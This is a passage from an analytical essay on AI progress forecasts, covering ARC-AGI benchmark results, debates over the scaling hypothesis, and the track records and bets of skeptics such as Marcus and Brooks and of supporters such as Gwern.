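For four years the test results favoured the skeptic. GPT-3 scored 0%, and the much more capable GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024, according to the ARC Prize organisation, which runs the tests. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the organisers' spending limit and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had included puzzles from the public training set in o3's training, as the rules allowed.

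ARC-AGI-2, with harder puzzles of the same kind, appeared three months later. Chollet and colleagues (May 2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes this ARC Prize result in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The third version replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that, at release, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results Mowshowitz quotes. He reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard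 setup.

Chollet's 2019 paper already discussed the corpus's weaknesses and planned refinements, and ARC Prize said the second version had been in development since 2022, two years before o3. The revision was therefore planned before a machine passed the first version, although releasing a harder test three months afterward looks like exactly what Gwern described. Chollet also wrote in December 2024 that he would stop when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, because general intelligence will then have arrived. Under that rule, a new version checks whether the gap still exists.

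A drawback of the rule is that no pass on any single version can satisfy it. Adding "AGI" to the test's name in 2024 also encouraged people to expect more from a pass than Chollet was willing to grant. Still, by his own standard, Chollet will have to concede if the designers can no longer find a gap to build a test on, and the evidence is moving that way. The first version lasted five years before a model passed 85%. The second lasted 20 months at most, and the third lost most of its difficulty in eight.

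### Whether the passes count as scaling

The scaling hypothesis held that scaling up would be enough, without new principles. OpenAI made GPT-3 by pretraining alone, which means training it to predict text. Laboratories have since added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They also let models reason at length before answering. Todd described the resulting systems as still "fundamentally based on LLMs" (large language models), with a lot of extra reinforcement learning.

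The Winograd schemas are the best evidence for Gwern, because most of the improvement came from pretraining. Marcus's prompts are less clear evidence. Alexander's full title was *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, but OpenAI had trained the 2022 version of GPT-3 further to follow instructions and had announced no increase in its size. ARC-AGI is the best evidence for the skeptics. Years of larger pretraining raised the score from 0% to 5%, and the jump came with o3, a model that reasons before it answers. Even so, o3's score rose another 12 points when it could use more computation on each puzzle, a kind of scaling that GPT-3's curves did not measure.

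The laboratories' own accounts give algorithms more credit than Gwern's later remarks suggest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 study of scaling laws that Gwern relied on. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives GPT-3's training as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so these Claude models used less than about 320 times as much computation as GPT-3.

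Gwern had considered increases of 100 to 1,000 times as the next step, and 320 falls within that range. But in a footnote he also estimated that predicting text as well as a person does would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation. He called the extrapolation irresponsible, and matching people at prediction is different from passing their tests. Even allowing for that, models became very capable with far less computation than the curves of 2020 seemed to imply. Gwern expected costs to fall, and used an estimate that the cost of a given performance halves every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the gain from better algorithms alone at about six times a year, which would make each operation 216 times as effective after three years.

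Skeptics can fairly conclude from this that making GPT-3 bigger would not have been enough, at least not at any price laboratories have paid. Gwern said in 2024 that he had been wrong early on to rank algorithms above compute, but Kaplan's account makes that ranking look less mistaken. Supporters of scaling can reply that Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments. They can also point out that Gwern asked in his essay whether GPT-3 would lead to a much larger network, trained on text, images and video, at the core of an agent that learns and plans across thousands of tasks such as coding. The answer in an editor's note from October 2025 is "Roughly, yes."

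The skeptics' own proposal fares worse. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) rejected the emphasis on ever more data and compute and proposed "a hybrid, knowledge-driven, reasoning-based approach" built around cognitive models. Reasoning did turn out to matter, but models acquired it through reinforcement learning on top of the pretraining he wanted to move away from. The closest match to his hybrid is a language model that can call other programs, like the version of GPT-4 that Davis and Aaronson tested. Its symbolic part is an ordinary calculator or code interpreter, and nobody had to build a model of the world into it.

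## Who put forecasts on record

Only forecasts made before GPT-3 came out in May 2020 can answer Gwern's charge. Later ones are still worth checking because by then people had seen what a bigger model could do.

### Before GPT-3

At least one well-known skeptic, the roboticist and persistent critic of AI hype Rodney Brooks, put dates on his predictions. He published tables of them on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every January since. According to *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023), entries give a year before which something will not happen, a year by which it will, or both. Some just read "Not In My Lifetime", which he takes to mean after 2049.

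In one entry, Brooks predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate, before 2023, a conversational agent that keeps track of a long context and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns. GPT-3 could have refuted this but didn't, since it could take in only about 1,500 words at a time and often repeated itself. ChatGPT came out a month before 2023 began, so he was either barely right or barely wrong. He also expected a "next big thing" beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and later said it was large language models. They came on time, but they are a form of deep learning, so they don't support his view that the field would have to move past it.

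Brooks also reviews his mistakes in public. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) has separate sections on what he nearly got wrong and what he missed eight years earlier. He retired the long tables in mid-2026, and one reason he gives in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* is that many things had gone in directions nobody expected. His record disproves the claim that skeptics made no falsifiable predictions, but he did not forecast what a language model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 would fail to do.

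Hardly anyone else forecast GPT-3 either. Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, made a forecast on 21 March 2019, five weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2. He correctly guessed that GPT-3 would appear in 2020 with between 100 billion and a trillion parameters. He was less accurate about its abilities. He expected it to translate, draw pictures from text and describe pictures in text, all at 70% of human performance, but GPT-3 could not handle images. He did not mention few-shot learning.

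The best evidence about the field as a whole is a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences to forecast AI progress. The respondents were not chosen for their doubts about scaling, so the survey's errors can't be attributed to skeptics as a group. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasts were reasonably well calibrated overall, but games and robotics progressed more slowly than the researchers expected, and language and programming progressed faster. Their median forecast for when a machine could write a high-school essay was 2026, but GPT-4 could do it in 2023.

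### What the loss curve predicted

Supporters of scaling did have one good forecast. In January 2020 the study led by Kaplan published a curve for how the loss falls as computation grows, and GPT-3 landed close to it four months later. *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses a version of the curve from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is the computation used in training, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of about 1.73. With a thousand times as much computation, the loss would be about 1.24. This prediction is falsifiable because a laboratory could refute it by training the larger model and measuring a loss of 1.5.

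It is still only a loss forecast, and nobody can work out from a loss of 1.73 or 1.24 whether a model will be able to add, for example. OpenAI tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit addition, with solved examples in the prompt. The six smallest, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, got fewer than 20% of the sums right. The next, with 13 billion, got more than half right and the largest got them all, although the loss curve had shown no such jump.

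Gwern also says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but he seems to have mixed two units. The 3.3 is in bits, because he took the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of 10 (roughly, the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between). Kaplan's study and the GPT-3 curve both use nats, which are based on the natural logarithm. In nats, GPT-2's loss is ln 10, or about 2.30, so the fall to 1.73 is only 25%.

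The formula also rules out a halving of the loss, which would take 2^(1/0.048), or nearly 1.9 million, times as much computation. GPT-3 used at most a few hundred times as much as GPT-2. The correction makes it even harder to infer abilities from the loss, because few-shot learning came with a much smaller improvement in loss than Gwern thought.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, hold supporters of the hypothesis to the standard Gwern set for skeptics. Like Gwern, they distinguish a weak version from a strong one, but they define the two differently. Their weak version holds only that the loss falls along a power law, like the curve above. They call this falsifiable but uninteresting, because nobody would care about the loss if it had no connection with ability. The strong version adds that new abilities emerge suddenly and unpredictably as the loss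 falls. They argue that no result can refute this until its supporters say which abilities will appear and when.

They state the weak version a little carelessly, saying that the exponent should lie between −0.1 and −0.35. As worded, GPT-3's −0.048 had already refuted it. They are more careful about sudden jumps, which can come from the way researchers score a test. They cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues in which jumps in arithmetic disappear if nearly correct answers earn partial credit. The jump in GPT-3's addition may be partly due to scoring, though a nearly right total is no use to someone who needs the right one.

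Gwern's own thesis is testable, but the results could take a long time to arrive. There would be strong evidence against it if a model predicted text as well as people do and still could not reason, or if the loss kept falling for years and no new abilities appeared. Until then, a supporter who predicts only that something new will emerge is about as hard to refute as a skeptic who predicts only that something will go wrong.

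After GPT-3, some people did try to forecast abilities. *Predictions for GPT-N* extended OpenAI's benchmark results by eye and concluded that about half of the tested skills would probably not improve much with size. One of those skills was choosing a sensible ending for a passage, which the HellaSwag benchmark tests. GPT-3 had scored 79% on it, and GPT-4 scored 95% three years later. A commenter on the post predicted that a company other than OpenAI would release a model with more than a trillion parameters to paying users before the end of 2020, but none did. The commenter had declined to bet on the prediction because betting money made them nervous.

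### What supporters forecast next

*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* lists Gwern's May 2022 predictions for the following two years, with notes he added later on how they turned out. He predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT came out six months later, and rival companies rushed to follow. Gwern calls this "the most important wrong prediction", but says he doesn't feel bad about it because nobody can predict a "Sputnik moment". He may be right, but he had mocked skeptics for making similar excuses.

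His other forecasts had mixed results. He suggested that automated theorem proving was "perhaps" close to a sudden leap, and it was. He expected the largest vision models to stop being fooled by doctored images, a forecast he now marks as "not yet proven". He also wrote that a successor to Gato, DeepMind's general-purpose agent, "may or may not show emergence", which no result could have refuted. He gave none of the forecasts a probability.

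Alexander did better by making a bet. He recalls on Astral Codex Ten that he had predicted later versions of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, would quickly fix its flaws. In June 2022 he bet a reader that within three years an image model would get at least three of five odd scenes right, such as an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, with ten attempts at each. He claimed victory prematurely after three months, then won in 2025. Gwern had wanted this kind of capability forecast, with a date and a pass mark, from the skeptics.

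Nostalgebraist, who had publicly revised his views on GPT-3, predicted in *GPT-4 prediction* that people would use GPT-4 for about the same kinds and amount of serious work as GPT-3. He preferred not to define this precisely, but he named results that would prove him wrong, such as a model that did everything expected of a junior programmer. GPT-4 couldn't do that, but people used it far more than they had used GPT-3.

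### What skeptics forecast next

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made one of the clearest predictions on the skeptics' side. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Anyone knows that the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". By 2023, OpenAI's models, trained mostly on text, were answering the question correctly. This counts against his prediction even if, as his defenders can reply, the interview itself had put the explanation into text, because he had said that text would never be enough.

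In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, published on Christmas Day 2022, Marcus made seven predictions about GPT-4, which came out less than three months later. He said it would amaze people but still make stupid mistakes, invent facts and reason unreliably. He also said it would solve many individual items from older tests but make mistakes on longer and more complex ones, so its perfect score on his 15 old prompts did not contradict him. His worst prediction was that developers would not be able to connect its output reliably to databases and other programs. OpenAI announced plug-ins within weeks of GPT-4's release, and today's coding agents depend on such connections.

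Marcus (2025), in *Review of past predictions*, judged that all but the seventh of his predictions had largely held for every model released in 2024. The seventh, about the eventual route to general intelligence, was still pending. He then reused the predictions for GPT-5, and admits in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5* that he replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" throughout and trimmed a few lines. The same text may have served for both models because the faults persisted. But "a significant number" of errors is as vague as the "lots of examples" in his earlier bet on GPT-4, so the forecast can come true for both models even if they improve a great deal.

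His bets are much better. In 2022 Elon Musk said that artificial general intelligence would most likely arrive by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, offered to bet that AI would not be able to do three of these five things by then:

- follow a film and explain its characters and their motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
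- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check

Marcus had put up $100,000, the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched it, and other experts raised the total to $500,000. Musk had not replied by 3 June 2022, when they published the terms. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus offered another bet, which he would have won. An investor proposed raising it to $10 million. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Musk's forecast "mostly false". It also marks as false a forecast that gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2025.

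Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which Marcus and Brundage published on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. They include versions of four of the five tasks from 2022, omitting the cooking one. Among the new tasks are learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs with no invented cases, and producing Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges decides, and each task may use about $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of work.

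At those odds, Brundage needs to be more than 20/22, or about 91%, sure of winning to expect a profit. Marcus can expect a profit if Brundage's chance of winning is any lower than that, so his acceptance is weak evidence of what he believes, as noted in the terms. In January 2025 he made a firmer forecast, with high confidence, that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of that year.

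The standard rose between the two bets. In 2022 Marcus would have accepted three tasks out of five as general intelligence, and in 2024 he and Brundage agreed that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of it. In early January 2025, Metaculus' crowd forecast *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Forecasters on the same site gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of his earlier tasks before 2030, so they expected him to lose the bet he had offered Musk.

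In December 2026, the bet with Brundage still has more than a year left. Brundage can win even if AI produces no prize-worthy books or screenplays, but AI would then have to do everything else on the list.

Another skeptic, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, had changed his mind by 2023. In an interview that year, which Planned Obsolescence quotes, he said he had thought that anything even remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away. He said that progress had "completely caught me off guard", and he compared what was coming to a tsunami. Gwern knew of few such admissions in 2020, and Hofstadter's is a thorough one.

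### How far off the forecasters were

People with no stake in the dispute also forecast badly. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, organised a contest for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They expected the best score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, but his forecasts a year later were much more accurate.

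"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" warned in 2021 that, if trends continued, scale alone would not bring much progress and researchers would need better algorithms. Google's Minerva, the model that scored 50%, was very large, but Google had also trained it further on scientific and mathematical text and had it generate many answers and choose the most common one. The warning was therefore partly right about the method, though progress came much sooner than the forecasters expected.

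Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Allowing six to 18 months for whatever those leaders promised in six would have worked well. Todd, who expected more progress than most, also counts his own misses.

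| What they forecast | Who | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
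| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The largest miss was by 28 years, on mathematics, in a survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who saw it coming. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

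Todd blames two errors for many of his misses. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

The forecasters were right about some things. Todd and most of the others expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far it hasn't had one.
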